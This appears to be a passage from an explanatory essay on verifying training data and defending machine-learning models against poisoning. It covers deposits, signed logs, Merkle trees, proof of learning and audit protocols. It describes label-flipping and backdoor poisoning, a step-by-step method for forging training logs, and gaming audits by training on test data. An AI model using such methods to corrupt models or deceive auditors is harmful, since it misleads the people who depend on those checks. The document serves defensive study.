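Honest uploaders pay for this deterrent whenever the platform makes a mistake. If it wrongly confiscates 2% of their deposits, each submission costs them 0.02 × 300 = 6 on average. The cost rises quickly as detection gets worse:

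| Chance of catching an attack | Deposit must exceed | Honest uploader's average loss per submission |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2 |
| 25% | 300 | 6 |
| 10% | 900 | 18 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 38 |

The calculation assumes that the platform catches the saboteur before he benefits. If it discovers the attack only after doctors complain, he has already gained his 100, and the deposit must exceed 400. The platform would also have to hold everyone's deposits long enough for such complaints to arrive. If he can recover 40% of a confiscated deposit through other accounts, the required deposit rises from 300 to 500 even when he is caught before he benefits.

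Deposits have an advantage over limits on accounts, because a platform can require a deposit for every record. A saboteur then pays as much to submit one record from each of thirty accounts as to submit thirty from one account. Extra accounts save him no money, though they may still make him harder to catch.

To keep its honest uploaders, the platform would have to pay them about 6 more per submission, and probably something more for tying up their deposit of 300. Many could not afford the deposit at all. For the suspended Outlier worker, $300 would have been at least ten times the disputed earnings. Adler and colleagues object similarly to paid accounts, arguing that they burden poorer users most and fail to stop the most profitable abuse.

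The 2% error rate may also be too low if the platform keeps the money it confiscates, because it then profits from its mistakes. Withholding wages creates the same incentive. In the version with a sponsor, Harris and Waggoner leave any undistributed reward money permanently locked in the program, so that the sponsor can't gain by supplying false test data. A platform could lock up confiscated deposits in the same way.

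Ambiguous records make wrongful penalties more likely. Harris and Waggoner give the example of a review calling a film "okay" when the only available labels are "happy" and "sad". They advise contributors to stick to unambiguous data, but a skin-cancer classifier needs difficult photographs as well as easy ones. If borderline cases carried a 20% risk of a wrongful penalty, each would cost an honest dermatologist 60 on average, so she would do better to upload only photographs of moles that are easy to diagnose. The company could refund the deposit whenever its experts disagreed about a photograph, but saboteurs would then choose borderline photographs for their false labels.

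Deposits are least useful against someone who values the damage far more than the money. Harris and Waggoner admit that "a wealthy and determined agent" could corrupt a model, and reply that users can go back to an earlier version. Users can do that only after somebody notices the problem, and by then doctors relying on the skin-lesion classifier might have missed melanomas. If a competitor stood to gain 1 million from the classifier's failure and had a one-in-four chance of being detected, the deposit would have to be more than 3 million to deter them. An honest uploader would then lose 60,000 per submission on average, so nobody honest would take part. The organisers of Poison Fountain might think a successful protest was worth a lost deposit.

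## Signed submissions and tamper-evident logs

A deposit doesn't prove what an uploader sent. The holder of account 1187 might still insist that he labelled all thirty photographs "melanoma". If the company's only evidence is a database that its own employees can edit, an outsider cannot tell who is right.

### The Scale AI spreadsheets

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, the owner of Outlier, kept accusations against its workers in files that were even easier to change. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises the reporters' findings from 85 Google Docs files. Spreadsheets listed workers' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers", and others named people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Contractors said that anyone with the link could open these documents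 and, in some cases, edit them.

Scale AI replied that it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages.

Ticong mentions no case of anyone tampering with a list, but the lists are poor evidence because someone could have. Any worker marked as a cheat, guilty or not, could say that a stranger had added his address. Google Docs keeps old versions of a file, but the history doesn't name people who edit through an open link without signing in. To contest the decision, workers whom the company had banned by mistake needed a record of their own work that the company could not alter.

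### From the upload to the training set

A platform can settle many of these disputes by fixing each record at the moment of upload and requiring a signature for every later change. On the skin-lesion website, this would take four steps:

1. The uploader's device hashes the photograph. It then signs that hash together with the label, the account number, the time, a unique submission number and the wording of the task.
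2. The company checks the signature and returns a signed receipt for the whole submission. The receipt includes a promise to log the submission within a day.
3. The company adds hashes of the submission and the receipt to an append-only log. It can add entries to this log, but it cannot remove or change one without leaving evidence.
4. Anyone who later changes the record signs a new entry containing the hashes of the old and new versions. The program that resizes photographs has its own key, and so does the dermatologist who corrects labels.

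The signature has to cover the task as well as the answer, because changing the task can change what the answer means. Suppose the form asks "Is this lesion harmless?" and the uploader answers "no". If someone later replaces the question with "Is this lesion cancerous?", a signature on the answer alone would still be valid.

If the account-holder sent "melanoma", he can now produce a receipt for that label. The log will either contain a change signed by whoever made it or contain no change, in which case the company has trained on a record it cannot explain. If he sent "mole", the label carries his signature, and he can deny sending it only by claiming that someone stole his key or used his account.

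A log doesn't stop an employee from changing a label in the copy that the trainer uses, so the trainer has to hash every record before training and reject any that differs from its latest logged version.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, called VAMP. The creator of a dataset signs a manifest, a file that contains hashes of the data and labels. When someone derives a new dataset or trains a model, a further manifest points back to the originals, so an investigator can trace a model to its sources. A ledger issues receipts that anyone can check without consulting the ledger. The creator can also hash a large dataset in pieces that match the batches used in training, so the software can check each batch just before using it. But a trainer who wants to try several batch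 sizes needs a separate set of hashes for each.

VAMP protects against insiders and against people who alter data in transit. Stokes and colleagues assumed that the manifest service, the ledger and all the system's computers were secure, and they did not test VAMP against a poisoning attack. Their assumption is reasonable for a trainer who downloads a well-known dataset, but less so for an uploader who suspects the company running the system. VAMP's signatures also come from the dataset's publisher, so if account 1187 had sent false labels, the company would have signed them along with everyone else's.

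### Finding one record among a million

An uploader should be able to check that his record is in the log without downloading all of it. For a log of a million records, the hashes alone would come to 32 megabytes. With a Merkle tree, he needs to download only 640 bytes.

To build the tree, the company hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, repeating until only one hash, called the root, is left. A million records take twenty rounds. If somebody changes a single label, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root.

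The proof for one record consists of the neighbouring hash at each of the twenty levels. The uploader hashes his own record, combines the result with the first neighbour and hashes again, then does the same with the other nineteen. If the final hash matches the root, his record is in the tree. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. The proof grows slowly, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash. A billion records would need thirty hashes, or 960 bytes.

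All this assumes that the uploader has the right root.

### Why outsiders have to watch

Suppose the account-holder sends thirty corrections, and the company doesn't want a hospital buying the classifier to know about them. The company could build two logs, one with the corrections and one without. The account-holder would receive a valid proof that his corrections were in the first. The hospital would examine the second and find nothing wrong. Neither could discover the deception alone, because each log is consistent with its own root.

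They would discover it by comparing roots. The company should therefore sign every root along with the date and the number of entries. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would be strong evidence of cheating, which either victim could show to a third party.

Someone has to compare the signed roots, and most uploaders won't. Independent monitors can do it by collecting the roots and exchanging them. They should also ask the company for a consistency proof, another short list of hashes, which shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The company could not produce this proof if it had rewritten an old entry.

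*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives Certificate Transparency as an example of tamper-evident logging. Certificate Transparency maintains public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browser makers and large websites have strong reasons to watch those logs. A skin-lesion website with 2,000 volunteers would attract less attention, and its log would offer no protection if nobody checked it. The website could ask a university and a patients' charity to save one signed root a day, which would take almost no storage.

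Outside copies also help establish when something happened. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature's date comes from the signer's own clock, which may have been set wrong on purpose, whereas a ledger preserves the order in which entries arrived. An uploader who sent a correction after the doctors complained could date it to the previous month, but it would still appear in the ledger after that month's entries.

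### Forty-eight truck labels

An insider may not have to change much. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a classifier on about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars made it mistake 95.7% of unfamiliar trucks for cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Adding a backdoor trigger, a visible patch on the pictures of the sounds, made no difference because the false labels were already enough.

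Those 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings used for training. Some of the other figures are puzzling. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so a classifier that had recognised them and then began misclassifying almost all of them should have lost about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. It lost none, perhaps because the original classifier was already poor at identifying trucks. A program that answered "car" every time would have scored about 84%. The paper also reports an experiment with 192 relabelled trucks, more than it says were available. The results show that changing a few labels can greatly affect a rare class, but the 95.7% figure should be treated with some caution.

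Dahme assumes an attacker who can change any unsigned file between the recording and the finished model, such as the spreadsheet of labels. In the proposed defence, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. A Merkle tree then covers every recording's identifier, label and file hashes, and its root goes into a public append-only log. The training program recomputes the root and does not start unless it matches the logged one.

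This defence would stop an employee who edited the labels after the company had built the tree. However, Dahme also includes a compromised labelling firm among the possible attackers, and the defence would not stop a firm that falsified the labels earlier, because the firm would sign its own false labels and the tree would preserve them. The paper gives no figures for the resources needed to run the defence.

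Dahme concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence, but the paper's own comparison of defences lists measuring accuracy separately for each class as a way to catch flipped labels. That check takes little effort and can reveal the damage regardless of who changed the labels or when. The signatures become useful afterwards, when the company wants to know who was responsible.

Such a dispute might arise many years later, so Dahme uses a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge most signatures used today. An uploader accused in 2040 could claim that somebody had recently forged his signature from 2026. If several outsiders had saved the log's root in 2026, they could show that the signed submission already existed then.

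### A valid signature on a false label

The main objection to all these systems is that they establish what somebody sent and when, but not whether it was true. Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". If the holder of account 1187 signs the label "mole" on a photograph of a melanoma, even a perfect log will only preserve the wrong label.

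Some cameras attach a signed statement of origin to each picture, following an industry standard called C2PA. The signature doesn't guarantee that the picture shows what it appears to show. Allen and colleagues note that someone can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with such a camera. The resulting photograph would carry a genuine signature.

A platform can, however, ask for evidence from a more reliable source than the uploader. Allen and colleagues describe a patient who downloads her medical record and sends it to a company that trains diagnostic models. The company can't tell whether she has altered the file. A cryptographic tool called an oracle would let her send the record with evidence that it came from her hospital's website, and the hospital wouldn't have to change the site. The skin-lesion company could request laboratory reports this way. To mislabel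 a melanoma, a saboteur would then need a false report on a real hospital's website, or a real report about a different lesion. Most harmless moles never go to a laboratory, though, so the company would have no reports for much of its data.

*Proof of Evaluation* (Ratnayake, Liyanage and Murphy) proposes checking data before it enters the ledger. Several participants run approved machine-learning models on each submission and vote on whether it is trustworthy, and only data that passes the vote is added. The paper reports that, in experiments with data from internet-connected devices, this greatly reduced the number of bad records accepted.

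It might do less against targeted poisoning. The paper suggests approving a model if it is, for example, 90% accurate on reference data. A model that missed every case of the rare melanoma could easily pass, and would then vote to accept the false labels. Participants also gain reputation by agreeing with the final decision, so one that correctly objected but was outvoted would have less influence next time.

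When a false record gets in, the platform can add a signed entry that marks it as wrong. The original remains visible, which is useful in a dispute. Ratnayake and colleagues mention blockchains that allow edits to old entries, but object that editing weakens the guarantee that makes a blockchain worth using.

### When the buyer signs too

Businesses that sell data to one another can demand more from each other than the skin-lesion uploader can from a large company over a web form. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system for a seller who delivers new data, such as sensor readings, every day or every few days to buyers who keep retraining their models on it. The seller is in the uploader's position and the buyer is in the trainer's. Oda assumes that their signing keys are safe but that either may lie. For example, the buyer might deny receiving a delivery, or the seller might deny sending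 it.

Before the first delivery of a batch, the seller records a hash of the original data on a blockchain. The buyer downloads its copy and signs that copy's hash, and the seller then signs and submits a transaction containing the signed hash. A smart contract checks the buyer's signature and links the entry to the previous delivery. If the buyer's model later failed, the buyer could give the file to an expert, and the seller could not plausibly claim to have sent a different file.

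The system also makes the buyer report what it did with the data. Within an agreed period, such as a day, the buyer has to register the hash of a model or other product that it made from the delivery. Otherwise the contract stops recording deliveries until the seller reinstates the buyer. But the contract cannot verify that a hash belongs to a real model, and Oda acknowledges that a buyer could register junk, so these reports don't prove what anybody trained on.

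The buyer downloads the data before the delivery entry exists, so a dishonest buyer might take the file and refuse to sign. Zhou and Gollmann's protocol prevents this by keeping the message encrypted until the recipient has signed. Attestream protects the seller by keeping each delivery small and letting him withhold the next one.

Each buyer gets a slightly different copy of the data, so the seller can identify who leaked it. In a table of locations, for example, the program moves each point by a random distance, typically around 55 metres. With fifty simulated buyers and moderate noise, forty leaked rows were enough to identify the right buyer every time.

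Oda claims that the seller cannot frame a buyer, because the buyer has signed the hash of its own copy. This claim seems too strong. The signature shows only that the buyer had the file. The seller's software made that copy and can make it again, so the seller could leak an identical file and blame the buyer.

Giving each buyer a different copy also makes poisoning harder to investigate. A buyer who suspects that the seller poisoned only that buyer's copy cannot check by comparing hashes with another buyer, because the hashes would differ anyway. An expert would need the seller's original and the buyer's secret pattern to work out whether the seller had changed anything else.

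### What a blockchain adds

An ordinary log depends on outsiders to save and compare its roots. On a public blockchain, many independent computers already keep the same entries in the same order. This makes it very difficult for a company to show different versions to different people, and the entries remain available even if the company goes bankrupt.

The price depends on what the company records. Oda, who co-invented the patented mechanism behind Attestream, measured its costs on a local test network. A full round, from preparing the data to passing on a model made from it, would cost about $13 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. It would cost about 13 cents on a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions in bundles and relies on Ethereum for security. These figures assume that one unit of Ethereum's currency costs $4,000. At the same prices, the skin-lesion company would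 pay roughly the following:

| What the company records | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|
| A million photographs, with a delivery entry for each | $4.27 million | $42,700 |
| One Merkle root a day for a year | $770 | $7.70 |

Once the company has a Merkle tree, recording every photograph separately would add little. The daily root already commits to all the photographs logged that day, though an uploader may have to wait until the next day for proof.

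Oda accepts that a blockchain is optional. An audited database could hold the signed records, with hashes posted to a public blockchain from time to time. Turning each record into a tradeable token, as some blockchain projects do, raised the cost of a round by 18% and did not strengthen the evidence.

A blockchain run only by the company and its business partners offers less protection, since they could agree to rewrite it. An ordinary log would probably be enough for the skin-lesion company if the university and the charity actually saved the roots. A public blockchain makes more sense when the parties cannot agree on anyone to trust with saving them.

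### Logging a web-scale dataset

A new crawl has no earlier hashes to check against, so a trainer could publish a log of everything its crawler collected, with each page's address, the time of the visit and a hash of the content. Allen and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, in which developers publicly commit to their training data so that people can check, for instance, that a model did not learn from their work.

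The hashes for 400 million images, about the number in LAION-400M, would take up a manageable 12.8 gigabytes, and the proof for one image would be 29 hashes long, or 928 bytes. The images themselves would take up far more space, but a hash is of little use to an investigator unless someone has kept the originals. Allen and colleagues observe that existing systems often store such material outside the blockchain, where users can't get at it.

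Suppose a trainer traces a backdoor to a website, and the owner replies that he published something else. The log would show when the crawler visited and what it collected. If the owner still had a copy of his page, he could hash it and compare the result with the log. A difference would support him, particularly if his domain had changed hands shortly before the visit. But many pages include advertisements or a visitor count that change the hash every time the page loads, so a difference would often have a harmless cause.

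A standard Merkle proof shows only that a record is present. To prove that a record is absent, the trainer can sort the hashes before building the tree, then show that the two hashes on either side of where the missing one would be are next to each other. An artist who received such a proof would know that her exact file was not in the dataset, but a cropped or compressed copy might be.

A public log would also help attackers, who could use it to check whether a planted page had been collected. Allen and colleagues also doubt that transparency will change much unless developers work out who should use the information and for what. For example, a person who found her photographs in a log would still need a way to prove that she owned them and to have them removed.

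### Permanent logs and deletion

A photograph of someone's skin is medical data, and the person in it may later want it deleted. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. But an append-only log is useful because nobody can erase anything from it.

The usual compromise is to keep personal data out of the log and enter only hashes. The company could then delete a photograph from storage without changing the log. But anyone with a copy of the photograph could hash it and confirm that it had been in the dataset. A label hashed by itself is even easier to identify, because an outsider could hash "mole" and "melanoma" and see which one matched. To prevent this, the uploader's device can add a long random number to each item before hashing it. Once the company deletes both the item and its random number, the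 hash can no longer be matched to anything. Regulators might still regard the remaining hash as personal data if it is linked to an account.

The company should hash the photograph and the label separately. Suppose a patient asks it to delete a photograph that account 1187 uploaded, and the account-holder is disputing the label. If one hash covered both items directly, deleting the photograph would make it impossible to check the label. With separate hashes, the company can delete the photograph and either side can still prove which label came with it. Dahme's tree has this property, since each entry combines the label with hashes of the sound files. Deleting the photograph would still make the diagnosis much harder to establish, because no expert could look at the image again.

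A log can reveal a lot about its users even if it contains no photographs or names. Oda concedes that Attestream's public records show who receives data, who trains on it and how often, and suggests using a new pseudonym for each data stream. A log of labelling work would also show when each account was active, which could reveal a worker's hours or a period of illness.

Data workers already object to how much platforms record. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that noyb, a European privacy group, filed five GDPR complaints against Outlier in October 2026. noyb questions whether Scale AI has lawful grounds for collecting information through identity checks and screen monitoring. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator had found it at fault by early November.

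To answer a worker who claims "I sent something else", a log of signed submissions needs only the record, the signature and the receipt, not pictures of the worker's screen. Screen recordings might help the company show who was at the keyboard or whether the worker was careless, but it would also have to collect them from every honest worker.

Saboteurs could also use deletion requests to destroy evidence. The holder of account 1187 could upload thirty false labels, wait for the company to train its classifier, and ask it to erase his data before any doctor complained. His entries would remain in the log, but nobody could tell whether he had written "mole" or "melanoma". The GDPR makes an exception for data that someone needs to bring or defend a legal claim, but the company would not yet know that it might need to bring one. It could tell uploaders in advance that it keeps signed labels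 for, say, two years after releasing a model, and delete the photographs sooner on request. It would then hold records on 2,000 volunteers for years in case one of them is a saboteur, and a regulator might reasonably ask whether that was proportionate.

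## Proving which records a model was trained on

A signed log of everything account 1187 sent would not prove that the company trained its classifier on the thirty mislabelled melanomas, so the account holder could still deny that it did. The company may also want to deny it. If a patient had asked the company to delete her photograph, for example, it would be safer to claim that the classifier never learned from it. In other disputes, the company might prefer to say that it did train on the mislabelled images, so that it could blame a stranger's false labels for the faults of a badly built classifier. Both sides have a motive to misdescribe the training set, and the company holds nearly all the evidence of what was in it.

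### What a finished model reveals

A finished classifier consists of numbers called parameters, and nobody can read the training set from them. But models usually fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and a membership test uses this difference. In the simplest version, the tester gives the classifier a photograph and checks whether its confidence in the label is unusually high.

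*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes the game that researchers use to score membership inference tests. The trainer tosses a coin to decide whether to show the tester a record from the training set or a fresh one, and the tester guesses which it is. The coin makes the two equally likely, which may not be true in a real dispute. Suppose a test flags 20% of the photographs that a classifier trained on and 1% of those it did not. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 20. Starting from even odds, one flag makes membership about 95% likely. If only one in a hundred of the candidate photographs was in the training set, the odds after a flag are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

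Testing all thirty photographs would help, because the company should expect about six flags if it trained on them and 0.3 if it did not. But this assumes that the test's errors are independent, and they may not be, because the photographs all show the same kind of melanoma with the same false label. A classifier that had learned the mistake from other uploaders might be confident about all thirty without having trained on any of them.

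### A log of the training run

Better evidence comes from the training itself. The training program takes a small batch of records, say 100 photographs. For each one it calculates a gradient, which describes how the error on that photograph would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then averages the gradients and takes one step:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient of the batch

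The program repeats this until it has gone through the whole dataset, usually several times.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at regular points, together with the batches and settings used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, re-runs the next step and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint. If the distance is within a small tolerance, the verifier accepts the step.

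A model with 5.7 million parameters takes about 23 megabytes per checkpoint at ordinary precision, so saving 10,000 checkpoints would take 230 gigabytes of storage. For a model with 2 billion parameters, 10,000 checkpoints would take 80 terabytes.

Training logs were first proposed as a way to prove who owned a model. A thief who copies a finished model has no training log, and inventing a plausible one should be about as hard as training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this reasoning fails when the trainer is the suspect, because the trainer already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that involve the disputed record.

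### How to forge a training set

A training step depends only on the batch's average gradient, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single parameter, three records with gradients of 2, 4 and 6 average 4, and so do three records with gradients of 3, 4 and 5. Either batch would move the model by the same amount. A real model has thousands or billions of parameters, and the averages have to match on all of them at once, so a forger looks for a close match instead of an exact one.

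Thudi and colleagues forge a log as follows:

1. Find a step whose batch contained the disputed record.
2. Draw a random sample from the rest of the dataset.
3. Assemble many candidate batches from that sample.
4. Starting from the saved checkpoint, calculate where each candidate would move the model, and keep the one that lands closest to the next checkpoint.
5. Write that batch into the log in place of the real one, and leave the checkpoints alone.

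The forger repeats this for every step that used the record. The model is unchanged, but the log now describes a training run without the record.

This takes one gradient calculation per candidate batch. To remove thirty photographs from a log that covers ten passes through the data, with 200 candidates for each step, the company would need at most 30 × 10 × 200 = 60,000 calculations.

Thudi and colleagues tested the method on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps landed about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded checkpoints. When the forger could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the distance most, because the averages of large random samples resemble one another. They also proved that a forger who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can meet any tolerance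 above zero, even with a substitute dataset that shares no records with the original.

One study of deletion requests considered a trainer who might forge a log to avoid the expense of retraining. It concluded that neither the finished model nor its log can prove that the trainer left a record out, and that an outsider has to audit the procedure itself.

### Using a forged log to answer a membership test

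Kong and colleagues used forging to answer membership tests. Suppose a patient's expert tests the classifier and concludes that the company trained it on the patient's photograph. The company responds with a "proof of repudiation", a log of training steps that could have produced the same model from a dataset without that photograph. Anyone can re-run the steps and confirm that they produce the model.

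Forging a separate log for every record would take too long, so the researchers reused substitute batches across many records, which was about a thousand times more efficient. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The two training runs may end in slightly different models, but the proofs held up well against five standard membership tests.

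Kong and colleagues say that such a proof raises a reasonable doubt, which seems right if the patient's only evidence is a membership test. But the proof establishes only that the company could have trained without her photograph, and it would do little to rebut a list of training files that the company had signed at the time. A verifier might also ask why an honest company was offering a reconstruction when it could have produced the original log.

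The method fails for outliers, records so unusual that no others have a similar effect on the model. Kong and colleagues proved that this failure is unavoidable for simple linear models. A melanoma labelled "mole" may well be an outlier among correctly labelled photographs. If the dispute concerned only one of the thirty, the other twenty-nine would be good substitutes. Forging would probably be much harder if the company had to deny using all thirty, because it would lose those substitutes.

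### Telling a forged step from a rounding error

A verifier who re-runs an honestly recorded training step rarely gets exactly the recorded result. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Training software often chooses the fastest order of operations as it runs, so even two runs on one machine can differ slightly. A forger hopes the verifier will mistake the mismatch from a forged record for rounding error.

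In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. They re-ran the recorded training steps ten times and noted the largest differences. They then forged steps with existing methods and measured the differences those produced. Some models used float16 or bfloat16, less precise number formats that speed up training.

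| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forged mismatch compared with ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One record in the batch | 32-bit or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One record in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same to 10 times larger |

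A careful verifier would therefore catch most forgeries. The exception is the last row, which matters because developers commonly train large models in bfloat16. Even then, the forger has to succeed every time the record appears in training. The mismatch was largest when the model was still getting the record badly wrong, as it usually does early in training. A false label would probably make forgery harder, since a model tends to take longer to learn a label that contradicts the rest of its data.

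The harder problem is choosing how much error to tolerate. When Suliman and colleagues re-ran a LeNet training step on the same graphics processor, the error was about 10⁻⁸, so the forged steps in the 2021 study, with errors of 10⁻⁶, would have stood out. But when the team re-ran the log on a different model of processor, the error rose to about 10⁻⁶ even with settings meant to make calculations repeatable. A verifier would therefore have to allow errors of about 10⁻⁶ to avoid rejecting an honest trainer with different equipment, and might then accept a forgery.

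Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would allow no error in reproducing a training step. They argue that the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce the step exactly, and they proved that the existing forging methods can't. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that repeatable settings gave zero error on the same hardware, but they consider a zero-error rule unrealistic where the original hardware is no longer available.

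Suliman and colleagues proved that, for a standard kind of network trained on one record at a time, no two different records give the same gradient, so a forger cannot find an exact match. With larger batches, infinitely many batches can match if pixels may take any value. But pixels in a real image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a match within this limit. The researchers conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn record almost never reproduces a given update closely unless someone has engineered it to do so. If the skin-lesion company also had to show a signed submission for every photograph in its log, it could not use engineered images without forging uploaders' signatures too.

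The simplest way to check which photographs a small classifier was trained on is to repeat the whole training run on the original hardware. If the declared photographs, program and seed reproduce every parameter exactly, it is very hard to argue that the company secretly used other photographs.

### Fixing the evidence before training

Forging depends on the trainer being free to rewrite the log afterwards and to choose the records in each batch. The company could give up both freedoms in advance. Before training, it would publish a commitment to the training set (such as the root of a Merkle tree), the training program and the starting parameters. The university that stores its log would then supply a random number, and a fixed rule would use that number to choose the photographs in each batch. If the company later swapped a batch, it would have to explain why the new one did not match the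 number. Thudi and colleagues left restricting the order of the data in this way to future work.

A commitment shows only which photographs the company declared. Someone still has to check the training to establish which ones the company used to produce the finished model.

In *Tools for verifying neural models' training data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that takes less computation than re-running every training step. Language models temporarily fit a piece of text unusually well after training on it, as Liu and Sharma explain in *Training Witnesses* (2026). A verifier can look for this effect in the checkpoints to see whether the declared data left the expected traces in roughly the declared order. The method is reasonably fast, but Liu and Sharma found that it could not reliably detect extra data, so the declared data could pass the check even if the trainer had added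 other records.

At the other extreme, a trainer can produce a cryptographic proof that every update was correct. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and dismiss such methods as usually too slow. They are surely right about language models. But a skin-lesion classifier of that size might need 10,000 updates, and proving them all would take less than three hours, so the company could consider this method if the proof system supported its kind of network.

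### Training witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system, released in September 2026, aims for something between these two. It produces a certificate, which they call a witness, while the model trains. At each step:

1. Software running beside the training program records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model before and after the update.
2. It signs the entry and adds it to an append-only log.
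3. Only then does a calculation based on the entry decide whether to check that step. In the main tests, this happened 1% of the time.
4. If the step is chosen, the software repeats the update with the declared batch and compares the results.

The trainer can't limit cheating to unchecked steps, because it must commit to each update before learning whether the software will check it. Suppose the company trained on the thirty photographs but declared other batches in their place. Each false entry has a 99% chance of going undetected, so the chance that all thirty go undetected is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If training made ten passes over the photographs, there would be 300 false entries, and the chance that all of them go undetected would fall to about 5%.

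Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for any amount of data large enough for meaningful poisoning. That may be slightly overstated, because a trainer who hid the 250 documents from the earlier gibberish experiment in 250 separate steps would still have an 8% chance of escaping detection. Using fewer steps would improve his chances but would also weaken the backdoor, as it did in that experiment.

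The formal guarantee is weaker than this arithmetic implies, because a trainer might find a change that leaves the fingerprint intact. A spot check would then catch him only if it happened to compare a changed parameter. Liu and Sharma searched for such changes in a model with 100 million parameters and found none that both usefully altered its behaviour and escaped detection.

An outsider with access to the model's parameters and training data can use the certificate to check whether a record was in the training data. With the parameters alone, he can check only that particular test examples were not used in training. If he can only query the model, he can't check either. A doctor who uses the skin-lesion classifier through a clinic's app can only query it, and so can the account-holder, unless the company lets an expert examine its files.

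The system uses little enough extra time and memory to be practical. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as training without the system. The tests covered language models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, so the extra time and memory needed for the largest commercial models are unknown.

The certificate has two limits in a dispute over photographs. As with any hash check, a resized copy of a photograph could count as absent. The certificate also covers only the training done after the trainer's starting model. If the company had adapted an existing image classifier, the certificate would not show whether the original developer had used the same photograph.

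### Commit first, audit second

Some protocols certify what a model can do without revealing its parameters. The trainer commits to the model and then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that it reaches 99% accuracy on the auditor's data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) that many of these protocols fail to ensure that the trainer commits before seeing that data.

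Suppose a hospital will buy the skin-lesion classifier only if it recognises the rare melanoma in each of ten new photographs. The present classifier recognises one case in ten. If the company has to commit to this classifier before seeing the photographs, the chance of passing is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the hospital sends the photographs first, the company can add them to the training set with the correct labels, train a new version, commit to it and score ten out of ten. The cryptographic proof would be valid whether the company committed before or after seeing the photographs, but the new classifier might still miss most other patients' melanomas.

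Luck and colleagues carried out such attacks. One of their models passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the attack. Like Thudi and colleagues, they call this "data forging", but their trainer uses the engineered records, whereas Thudi and colleagues' forger only pretends to have used the substitutes.

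Three of the nine published schemes examined were vulnerable. Another three gave too little detail for a firm verdict but suggested using public test data, which a trainer could study in advance. The remedy is to test a committed model on data that is independent of both the model and its training set. An auditor who reuses a test set loses that protection once the trainer has learned what is in it.

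The order of events matters just as much in a dispute over what the company trained on. If the company had published a commitment to its list of training files in June, before doctors complained in July, it could not have tailored the list to the complaint. If it waited until August, it could leave out the thirty photographs to protect itself, or add them to blame the account-holder.

### When the trainer controls the machine

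Liu and Sharma's system runs on the trainer's own computer. They assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify the hidden program that signs the certificate, and they acknowledge that they have not commissioned a full professional security audit. They asked an AI agent to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. That is weak evidence that the system would withstand a company with a lawsuit at stake and months to work on it. A cryptographic proof that the signing program ran correctly could replace their assumption about the trainer, but it would be slower.

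Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, address a similar problem with researchers who might invent their results. They insist that an independent service hold the signing key, because a researcher with the key could sign anything. Their software also reports every run it observes, including failures, so that researchers can't hide unfavourable ones. It can't report runs that take place elsewhere, and a tampered operating system can give it false readings. Even without these limits, it would not settle the dispute over account 1187, because it deliberately avoids reading the training data.

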